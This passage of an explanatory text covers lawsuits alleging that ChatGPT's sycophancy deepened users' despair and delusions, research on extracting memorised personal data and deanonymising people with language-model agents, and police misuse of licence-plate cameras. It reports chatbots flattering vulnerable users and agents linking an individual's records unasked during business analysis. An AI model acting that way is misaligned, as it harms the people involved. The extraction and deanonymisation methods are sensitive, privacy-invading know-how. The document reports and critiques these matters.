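In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide on 11 April, sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him deeper into hopelessness when a trusted person might have urged him to get help. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that the complaint also alleges OpenAI could have detected and stopped such conversations, as it does with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. Adam died before the flattering update, so the case concerns an earlier version of GPT-4o.

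Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". The following month, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

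OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, it argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited everyone from using the service for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. In a separate case over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

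The word "misuse" fits the gunman's case better than the teenager's. The gunman aimed to harm other people, so any help he got from ChatGPT was deliberate misuse on his part, whatever OpenAI should have done about it. A suicidal teenager may also be seeking harm in a literal sense, but the safeguards exist to protect him. The Raines also allege that the conversations deepened their son's despair. If so, the chatbot's behaviour partly caused his intention to harm himself, and his breaking the terms of use does not explain that behaviour.

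No court had settled these questions by late 2026. In February the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve cases, including the Raines', and paused them until a judge could be assigned to manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. The petition describes ChatGPT as defectively designed, citing its sycophancy, humanlike manner, memory for intimate details and constant availability. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the son's estate over the Connecticut deaths, as reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That ruling concerned an overlap with a case in state court and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

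The number of cases is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly claim that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its products. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that the families still did not know whether the company could be held legally responsible.

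### When a side effect becomes a choice

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the April launch belongs under "foreseeable but missed". Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec discouraged it, but the launch process did not include a test for it. The testers' unease was a reason to investigate further, but it was too vague to count as knowledge of the harm. The plaintiffs allege that there were much clearer warnings before GPT-4o's first release in 2024. If documents confirm this, the decision to release the model then would belong under "known and accepted".

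By 27 April OpenAI certainly knew about the problem, and it acted within hours. But the rollback restored an earlier GPT-4o that was still sycophantic, though less so. Any company that knowingly keeps such a model in service accepts some sycophancy. That can be defensible if the company measures the remaining harm and works to reduce it, since no chatbot will be free of errors. It is much harder to defend leaving the flattery in place because users come back for it.

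The states go further and present the sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and increase engagement. The test of intention from the example of Bob's garage applies here. Suppose people would have returned just as often without the flattery. If OpenAI would then have had no use for it, the flattery was a means to an end and OpenAI intended it, even if nobody wanted the distress that followed. OpenAI quickly withdrew the version even though test users had liked it, which is evidence against such an intention, but by then the public reaction had also given the company a commercial reason to withdraw it. Internal messages about why OpenAI chose its reward signals would be better evidence than the sycophancy or the withdrawal, and the plaintiffs can ask for them in the San Francisco cases.

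## How language models expose personal information

A language model can expose private details without a mistake as specific as the hospital score's proxy or OpenAI's thumbs-up signal. Developers train these models to predict text, much of it from the web, where people reveal their names, addresses, opinions and habits. A model may repeat part of its training data, such as a phone number (memorisation). It may also work out a fact that someone never disclosed from what they did write (inference), or help match an anonymous account to a named person (deanonymisation). All three can happen without the developer intending them, and only memorisation requires the person's details to be in the training data.

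### Memorisation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in the training data, given the tokens before it. For a passage of *n* tokens, the overall probability is a product:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model is trained to predict text, and a model that had memorised every training passage would predict those passages perfectly. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, could reproduce some of that text word for word. Many researchers had assumed that large models memorised very little, because they predicted new text almost as well as their training text. GPT-2 had memorised passages even though its average error was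 only about 10% smaller on training text than on new text.

Carlini and colleagues call a string of text extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. They also count how many training documents contain the string. A private person's phone number may appear in only one or two documents, whereas a city's postcode appears in thousands and repeating it harms nobody.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" describes how researchers generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, inspected 1,800 of the most suspicious and confirmed with OpenAI that 604 contained memorised text. Of these, 46 were non-news samples that named individuals, and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private people. Some of the memorised text no longer appeared on the web pages it came from. One sample described a real murder but wrongly named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub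 shooting as the killer. Memorised text can also appear when no one is trying to extract it. At least one of the 1,000 samples that OpenAI published to demonstrate GPT-3, the next model, contained a memorised passage.

A model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each copy adjusts the weights in the same direction. Larger models memorise more because they have more room for rare details. Carlini and colleagues observed both effects using a single training document that listed some web links more often than others. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every tested link that appeared at least 33 times and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. A medium-sized version reproduced only some of the frequent links, and the smallest reproduced none without extra help.

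### What measurements show in 2026

Estimates of how much training data models memorise vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites a range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a common test, which gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. With shorter passages, a model may guess correctly without having memorised the text.

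In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model seems to have memorised text that it can simply predict. They gave OLMo 2, an open research model, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of similar passages it had never seen. When the test required only ten more tokens, the model completed the unseen passages about 24% as often as the training ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text.

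The same comparison can also reveal memorisation that ordinary tests miss. For 50-token passages from books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was enough to suggest that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a passage, because comparable unseen text was even less likely. But at that probability, someone would need about 10²⁷ attempts to see the passage once. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

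How often a model repeats personal details depends heavily on the test. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia, a family of research models, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from its training data. Given up to 80 tokens of the text before each item, the largest model tested repeated 13.6% of the items exactly and the smallest 2.7%. The models repeated email addresses most often, at almost 20% for the largest model, and phone numbers much less often.

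Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such tests overstate the problem. If the text before an email address gives a person's name and employer, a model can often guess the address without having memorised it. The researchers tested older multilingual models in 32 languages, and the largest reproduced about 1% of email addresses. In those cases, the preceding text revealed about 90% of the address on average. Several of the correctly reproduced phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded cases with such strong clues, the success rate fell to almost zero.

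Subramani and colleagues did not control for these clues, so their 13.6% probably includes some guesses. A correct guess still exposes the address, but deleting the address from the training data would not prevent the guess. Neither study tested current commercial models, whose training data is mostly secret. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier research did extract near-verbatim training text from large production models.

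Memorisation in GPT-2 was arguably "foreseeable but missed" on the scale from the pharmacy example, since researchers had already found it in smaller models. A developer who trains on unfiltered web pages today knows about the risk. Filtering out contact details and removing duplicate text reduce it, and the makers of the first OLMo model filtered personal information from their training data. But filters miss some personal information, so developers must still decide how much memorisation to tolerate.

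### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a model does. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ only because one of them includes a particular person's record. Let *M* be the whole process of training a model and getting output from it, and let *S* be any set of possible outputs. The process is differentially private if, whichever of the two sets includes the record,

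Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Adding or removing the record can therefore change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) give stronger privacy.

Suppose ε = 1, δ is one in 10 million, and a model trained without Maria's record has a one-in-a-million chance of printing her phone number by luck. With her record in the training data, the chance is at most 2.718 × 0.000001 + 0.0000001, or about 2.8 in a million. Without this limit, a model that had memorised her number might print it almost every time, given the right preceding text. The usual way to enforce the limit is to cap how far each training example can move the model's weights and add random noise to every adjustment.

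The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If each web page is a record and ten pages give Maria's number, the permitted factor grows to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The probability that her number appears could then reach about 2%, even before counting delta, which also grows. Carlini and colleagues point out that web data rarely has labels showing whom each page concerns, so it is hard to protect people instead of pages. The noise also makes training slower and models less accurate, especially on rare facts. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not use the technique.

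Even perfect differential privacy would not protect text that a user types into a chatbot, because it limits only the effect of including a record in the training data, and the user's text is not in that data. It also does not remove general knowledge, which a model would learn with or without any one person's record. That knowledge can be enough to reveal where somebody lives.

### Inference of personal attributes

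Language models can infer personal facts that a writer never states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of how well they do this from ordinary writing, opens with a Reddit user's complaint about a junction on their commute where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The user never mentions a city, but hook turns are strongly associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 identifies the city.

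The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 randomly chosen Reddit profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could tell about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave the comments to nine models and compared the models' answers with the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was most accurate for sex, at 97.8%, and least accurate for income, at 62.5%. It was 86.2% accurate for location, which it had to name without a list of options.

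These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users to confirm their personal details. The readers had an advantage over the models because they could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times as fast.

After a commercial Microsoft tool had deleted places, names, dates, ages and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 still got the commenter's location right about 55% of the time. It could use local slang and other context that the tool had left in. A model can reveal memorised information only if it was in the training data, but it can infer personal details from any text someone gives it, including a private message or a leaked file.

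Later systems reached similar accuracy with less human help. AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that Du and colleagues described in 2025, extracted sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with a reported accuracy of 85% to 92%. Researchers have also begun to study what people reveal through their own assistants. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether a reader could guess a private fact from a message that an assistant sends for its user. For example, if an assistant asks a hotel for a fridge in the room, the hotel might guess that the guest takes insulin, even though the message doesn't mention a medical condition.

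Developers cannot easily remove a model's ability to infer personal details because it comes from the same general knowledge that makes the model useful. For example, an assistant that infers a user lives in Melbourne can suggest the right tram. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference from a user's chat history as both central to personalisation and a growing privacy risk. Whether an inference does harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

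### From film ratings to anonymous accounts

Deanonymisation is older than language models. In October 2006, Netflix published more than 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It had removed the subscribers' names and told contestants that only ratings and dates remained. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that the ratings and dates were enough to identify people.

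Few people watch the same films at the same time, especially obscure ones. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared what an outsider might know about a subscriber with every record in the dataset, giving more weight to rarely rated films. A film that 100 people had rated counted 2.5 times as much as one that 100,000 had rated. They accepted the best match only if it clearly beat the second best. With eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, they could pick out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of records.

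To connect records to real people, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix dataset with public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database. They found two extremely strong matches. One user's full Netflix history suggested his political and religious views, which his public ratings had not revealed. The sample was too small to show how many subscribers someone could identify this way, and the researchers had no independent confirmation of the two matches.

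The older method of identifying Netflix subscribers from their ratings needed neat tables of data and an expert to design the scoring. An AI agent can now do the matching from plain instructions. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix test with pools of 1,000 subscribers and deliberately inaccurate clues. Given two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right person 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them exceeded 97%.

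In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary posts rather than tables of data. They used people who had publicly linked their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check matches without exposing anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then tested whether language models could match the accounts to the profiles. For Reddit, they split each user's posts into two artificial accounts.

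In the first experiment, an agent with web search tried to identify 338 Hacker News users from summaries of what each had revealed about themselves. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. It therefore identified 67% of all the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a system with four stages. A language model summarises the revealing details in each account, a search finds similar accounts, a stronger model picks the most likely match, and a confidence score determines whether the system answers. The table gives the main results.

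| Task | Possible matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user with web search | Anyone on the web | 67% | 90% |
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user across film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts across a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | 99% |

An adaptation of the Netflix method found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn users' accounts. The new system did worse on the film forums because many users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, it identified 3.1% of those users but 48.1% of those with at least ten films in common, which suggests that people who write more are easier to identify.

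### How far the results carry over

People who link their accounts publicly probably take less care over anonymity than people with something to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. In most of their tests, every account also had a true match somewhere in the pool. A real searcher often cannot know that, and false matches become more common when true ones are rare. The paper gives a formula for precision:

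Precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, *T* is how often the system finds it, *F* is how often it picks someone else instead, and *G* is how often it names somebody when no match exists. Suppose *T* is 50% and *F* and *G* are both 0.5%. If every account has a match (π = 1), precision is 0.5/0.505, or 99%. If only one in 100 has a match (π = 0.01), precision is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00005 + 0.00495), or 50%, so half the people named would be the wrong ones.

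A cautious searcher can choose to propose a match only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9% of those accounts, and 90% of the matches it proposed would be correct. Estimates for such rare matches are uncertain.

Interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025 provide a more realistic test because the company had redacted them to protect the participants. Lermen and colleagues' agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews, including those with creative and other workers, and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. Its checks may have missed some true matches, but most participants still seem to have been much harder to identify than the Hacker News users.

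Wen and Li also built 822 artificial interviews around real people with public profiles, so they would know the right answers. The best current models identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models did so in 15% to 28% without web search, so facts memorised in training can also help with deanonymisation. Hiding names and other identifying terms gave little protection. In a sample of interviews where models had already identified the person, at least one model could still do so in 85.3% after those terms were hidden.

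### When the same ability serves a stalker or a state

An AI agent can identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables, one anonymous and one with customer identifiers, and asked ordinary business questions, such as whether people who write reviews spend more. Only one person appeared in both tables. Nobody asked the agents to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. Such a disclosure would be an unintended harm, because the analyst wanted only a statistic.

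A stalker who knows a woman's name could deliberately use the same ability to look for the account where she writes anonymously, which is the LinkedIn task in the table. A government could instead start with a critical post and look for its author. Lermen and colleagues mention dissidents, journalists and activists as possible targets, and fraudsters who want convincing details about their victims as possible attackers. Someone with access to location tracking or stolen records could then use a name to find a person's movements or medical history.

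A skilled investigator could already do much of this by hand. Language models mainly reduce the cost, which makes more people worth investigating. At $4 a profile, searching for the people behind 10,000 accounts would cost $40,000, which a state could easily afford. A stalker looking for one person would pay $4.

A chatbot's operator can also misuse its ability to infer personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot secretly instructed to find out its users' age, sex and place of residence. The users were also chatbots, instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the first chatbot correctly inferred 59.2% of the facts. When the operator has bad intentions, advising users on how to choose a trustworthy service matters more than filtering what they ask.

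Some safeguards work much better against accidents than against misuse. When Ko and colleagues added privacy instructions to the prompt, Claude 4.5's accidental links fell from 77% to 7% on average, while its task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the request named a target, the instructions cut successful links from 98% to 3%, but the task-completion score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. A company can add such instructions to its own tools, but a stalker who writes the prompt will leave them out.

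Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block deanonymisation with refusals built into the model, because each stage looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking. They suggest that websites also limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying of posts. Checking only the final answer is not enough either. Wen and Li found that in 37% of cases where privacy instructions led agents to withhold a name, the agents had already retrieved it, so it could remain in a search log even if the user never saw it.

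### The shared chats that appeared on Google

In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches because OpenAI had given users a way to publish them. A user could create a link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines find it. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations, according to The Washington Times (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported that some contained highly personal or sensitive information.

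OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "a short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations", quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. The company concluded that the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Three weeks later, Fortune reported that conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok, were also appearing in Google results.

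In these cases, the software published what it was designed to publish. No model had memorised or inferred anything, so differential privacy would not have helped. OpenAI could point to the two steps each user had taken, and some users surely wanted an audience, but a person may tick a box while thinking only of the friend who will receive the link. That mistake was easy to foresee, so the exposure looks like a harm from intended use that OpenAI should have caught before launch.

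This exposure was also far easier to stop than memorisation, since OpenAI could remove the option without retraining a model. Conversations already in search results were harder to remove. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* warned that deleting a shared link might not immediately remove it from the results. Users may also be identifiable even if they leave out their names. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group of at most 12 people, after replacing names, email addresses and file paths. The agent combined the topics, rough locations and dates with public career histories and correctly named one member of the group.

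## Licence-plate cameras: false matches and police stalking

Automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs) photograph passing vehicles, read the plates with image-recognition software, and record the time and place of each sighting, so a police officer with access can look up where a person's car has been. US police use them to find stolen cars and missing people. But errors involving these systems have led officers to hold innocent drivers at gunpoint, and dozens of officers face accusations of using them to follow wives, girlfriends and former partners.

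Flock Safety, the leading supplier, installed its first camera in Atlanta in 2017. The company says it now has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, recording 20 billion plate scans a month, according to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The software reads the characters in each photograph of a plate and compares them with a "hot list" of plates linked to stolen cars, arrest warrants and other serious matters. It alerts the police if it finds a possible match. Every sighting goes into a database, even if the plate is not on the list. An officer can later search for a plate number to see where cameras recorded it, or for a type of vehicle, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. Flock does not require a warrant for a search. Police forces can also share their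 records across city and state lines, so one search may cover thousands of camera networks.

### How innocent drivers get stopped

The Institute for Justice is a US law firm that campaigns against warrantless use of these cameras and represents residents suing two cities over them. Its *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) analysed 27 cases of wrongful stops since 2018 and attributed about a third to machine error. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misunderstood the system's output. Officers pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases.

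Licence-plate cameras often confuse similar characters, and dirt or a plate holder can also cause misreads. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a Flock camera misread a 7 as a 2. Officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Other false alerts result from Flock's decision to send alerts for partial matches, which police requested because they sometimes have only part of a plate number. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a search for "34 DTM" also flags "34 10 DTM" and that Flock trains officers to check for the difference.

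A camera can also read a plate correctly and match it to a list that is wrong or out of date, which a more accurate camera would not prevent. In 2018 officers stopped Brian Hofer and his younger brother at gunpoint, as he told CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*. Their rental car had been reported stolen, and nobody had updated the list after police recovered it. In Colorado, officers repeatedly stopped several drivers whose plate numbers other officers had put on a list by mistake.

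In other cases, officers treat a sighting as proof of guilt. San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking but had no plate number. Flock's search by description found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

Lindsey Isaacs had a similar experience in Florida. On 4 October 2025, a speeding Dodge Durango caused a crash on Interstate 4 that killed three people. One witness remembered a black Durango, and cameras had recorded Isaacs's black Durango about three miles away two minutes before the crash. But a 911 caller had described a maroon Durango and given part of a plate number that did not match hers, and another witness had the maroon car's full plate number. Her arrest report mentioned none of this, according to FOX 35 Orlando's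 *Wrongful hit-and-run arrest*. The Florida Highway Patrol kept her car for six months before arresting her in April 2026. She faced eight felony counts, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), and spent 13 days in jail before prosecutors dropped all the charges. A second Highway Patrol team found no crash damage on her car, and prosecutors charged another driver.

Isaacs told a US Senate subcommittee on 23 September 2026 that the technology was "dangerous", according to WFTV's *Lindsey Isaacs calls license plate readers dangerous at Senate subcommittee* (2026). The chief executives of Flock and three other surveillance companies declined to testify, Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026) reported. In her case, though, the camera had correctly recorded her car on the same road, and the troopers had stronger evidence pointing to someone else. Isaacs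 has also sued the Highway Patrol, alleging that troopers swore to damage that did not exist, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida woman wrongly arrested in deadly I-4 crash sues FHP troopers*. If a court agrees, false testimony caused part of the harm, and better cameras would not have prevented that part.

### Why most alerts can be false

Few of the cars that pass a camera are wanted, so false alerts can outnumber correct ones even when misreads are rare. Suppose a city's cameras make one million scans in a week, and 100 of those scans are of cars on the watch list. The system correctly flags 95 of them. It also misreads 3 in every 10,000 of the other plates as a listed one, which adds about 300 false alerts. About 76% of the 395 alerts are therefore false.

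So few cars are wanted that false alerts would outnumber correct ones if the system wrongly flagged more than about one innocent car in 10,500. Halving the error rate would still leave 150 false alerts for every 95 correct ones.

Cameras misread plates far more often than they cause false alerts, because only a small fraction of misread plates could match one on the list. Flock claims that its cameras capture 93% of plates accurately. The Institute for Justice points out that this still implies more than a billion wrong readings a month.

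The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies, and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads. The causes included similar-looking characters and blurred images (Carscoops, 2026). The department says that none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because staff check every alert before acting on it.

This kind of check would also make alerts in the invented city much more reliable. If a dispatcher compares each photograph with the listed plate and rejects 99% of the false alerts while keeping all the correct ones, officers receive 95 correct alerts and 3 false ones, so about 97% of the alerts they receive are correct.

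The number of alerts makes them hard to check. Oakland's Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million in 2025, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, and the police left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off. That is about 3,000 a day, which would take 50 hours to check at one minute each. Errors also get past officers. Oak Park, Illinois, published regular reports on its stops, and in a typical period, at least a third of those that followed a Flock alert ended with police releasing the driver because of problems with the data.

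### Officers who tracked partners and critics

Marci Bakely of Jefferson, Georgia, could not understand how her former boyfriend, Michael Steffman, always knew where she had been. She searched her home for hidden cameras and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker. Steffman was the police chief of a town about 15 miles away. In July 2024 he told her by text message that he had used a Flock licence-plate camera, and promised not to look again. Search logs later showed that he had looked up her plates and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times. He died in April 2026, before a court had decided the charges against him of stalking, harassment and misuse of licence-plate readers.

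Bakely did not feel safe reporting him to the police force he ran. A judge had refused her a restraining order because she could not prove the abuse was continuing, and she had no access to records that would have shown it. Location tracking can harm a victim even when nobody is looking. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Post that an abuser does not have to watch all the time if the victim believes he could be watching at any moment.

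The Post found that authorities had charged at least 50 officers with unauthorised use of plate readers or accused them of it; 46 of the cases involved Flock. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, those people's new partners or women they wanted to meet.

Only some of these cases have ended in convictions. Victor Heiar, a police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking after tracking his estranged wife, and received 18 months' probation. A California jury convicted a former deputy, Alexander Vanny, on 10 charges, and he received six years in prison. He had also followed his former fiancée and hidden a camera in her roommate's bathroom, so his sentence does not show how courts punish plate searches alone. In Wisconsin, an officer has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office after allegedly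 using Flock to check whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted searching for her car and had labelled the searches "welfare" checks. Idaho's attorney general did not charge a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car, partly because misusing plate readers was not itself a crime under state law.

In October 2026, Tyler Murkerson sued Flock, Coweta County in Georgia, its sheriff and others, claiming that deputies had tracked his car because he was already suing the sheriff over an earlier arrest. *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (Torpey, 2026) describes five searches over 197 days in 2025, each across the networks of more than 6,000 agencies. The log shows the stated reasons for only two of the searches, "info" and "37". Murkerson argues that neither refers to any investigation, and that Flock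 is also at fault because its software let officers type anything as a reason.

These allegations remain unproven. The log can show who searched for the car and when, but proving retaliation requires showing why. Five searches are also far fewer than the hundreds in many of the stalking cases, and a deputy might have had a legitimate reason that he failed to record. A rule requiring a real case number would have made it easier to check whether he had one.

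### What the Institute for Justice has counted

The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) is the most comprehensive public list of such incidents. It draws on news reports and public records and covers only fixed cameras, not those on police cars. It lists 279 incidents, two of them uncategorized.

| Type | What it includes | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-law-enforcement use | Personal or unspecified misuse by an officer | 131 | 47% |
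| Stalking | Tracking a partner, former partner, romantic rival or relative | 82 | 29% |
| Error | A misread plate, or an officer's misreading of the data | 36 | 13% |
| Other misuse | Broken policies, unauthorised data sharing and other cases | 28 | 10% |

The list therefore has far more entries for misuse than for error, but this does not show that misuse happens more often. Officers who misuse the system usually get separate entries, even if they work in the same department, while Roseville's 1,011 misreads share one. A driver whom police stop and release after two minutes may also never appear in a news report.

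Some entries don't involve anyone who wanted to cause harm. One Georgia deputy lost access to the system for looking himself up, and the "other misuse" category includes cameras in Maine that kept data longer than state law allowed. Many entries describe a suspension, a resignation or a criminal charge, but few record a conviction. The institute also has an interest in drawing attention to abuse, since it is suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, over their cameras. But each entry links to its source, so readers can check it.

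The list has grown quickly. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) put it at just over 140 incidents when it launched in August 2026. Many of the newer entries followed audits or questions from reporters, so much of the growth probably reflects closer scrutiny. Earlier internal checks had found little. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reviewed stalking cases and noted that most came to light only after victims complained.

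### Lawful searches and a record of everyone

Most drivers recorded in these databases are not suspected of anything, and most searches involve neither a misread plate nor an officer stalking someone. San Jose's database handled an average of 15,000 searches a day in the second half of 2025, none of which needed a warrant or a supervisor's approval, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. Even if every search served a real investigation, the city would still hold a record of where its residents had driven. This loss of privacy is a harm from intended use, because it occurs when the system works as designed.

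One sighting reveals little, but a series of them can reveal private facts about a driver, much as language models can infer private facts about a writer from ordinary text. A car that passes a camera beside a dialysis clinic every Monday, Wednesday and Friday probably belongs to a patient or a member of staff. Other patterns can suggest where the driver worships, who they are seeing and which protests they attend. Roseville's police respond that their cameras take pictures at single points and do not follow vehicles continuously. That is true, but adding cameras brings their combined records closer to continuous tracking.

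Agencies also find new uses for camera data once it has been collected. Over several years, more than 140 agencies searched the data from Dayton, Ohio, for immigration-related purposes, although city policy did not allow it. Unlike police who use the cameras to stalk someone, these officers were doing official work, but residents who had accepted the cameras for finding stolen cars had not agreed to immigration searches.

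Courts disagree about whether such searches need a warrant. A federal judge ruled in favour of Norfolk's cameras, and the residents the institute represents said they would appeal. Torpey reported that in October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a warrantless search, writing, "This is a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance."

### Flock's position and the benefits police report

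Flock says that its customers own the data and that officers who abuse the system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The 46 Flock cases in the Post's count would be about one user in 3,000, though nobody knows how many other cases went undetected. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told the Post that misuse is inevitable and that the company's job is to help catch those responsible. Flock says it helped with more than a million criminal investigations in 2025, and Langley has called the balance "a trade-off that I can make". On the scale from the pharmacy example, an officer who stalks his former wife intends the harm, while Flock has known about such misuse and accepted it because it considers the product valuable.

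Roseville's police department says the cameras helped it find suspects in attempted murders, armed robberies, burglaries and stalking cases. Langley cites the rescue of an abducted girl in Tennessee. These examples show that the cameras can help, but not how many of the cases police would have solved without them. Oak Park's civilian oversight board found no evidence in 2025 that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any investigation since they were installed in 2022, and the village ended its contract.

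### Which safeguards help against which harm

A measure that prevents wrongful stops may do nothing about stalking, because the person who would carry out the check may be the stalker.

| Safeguard | False matches | Misuse by officers | Routine tracking |
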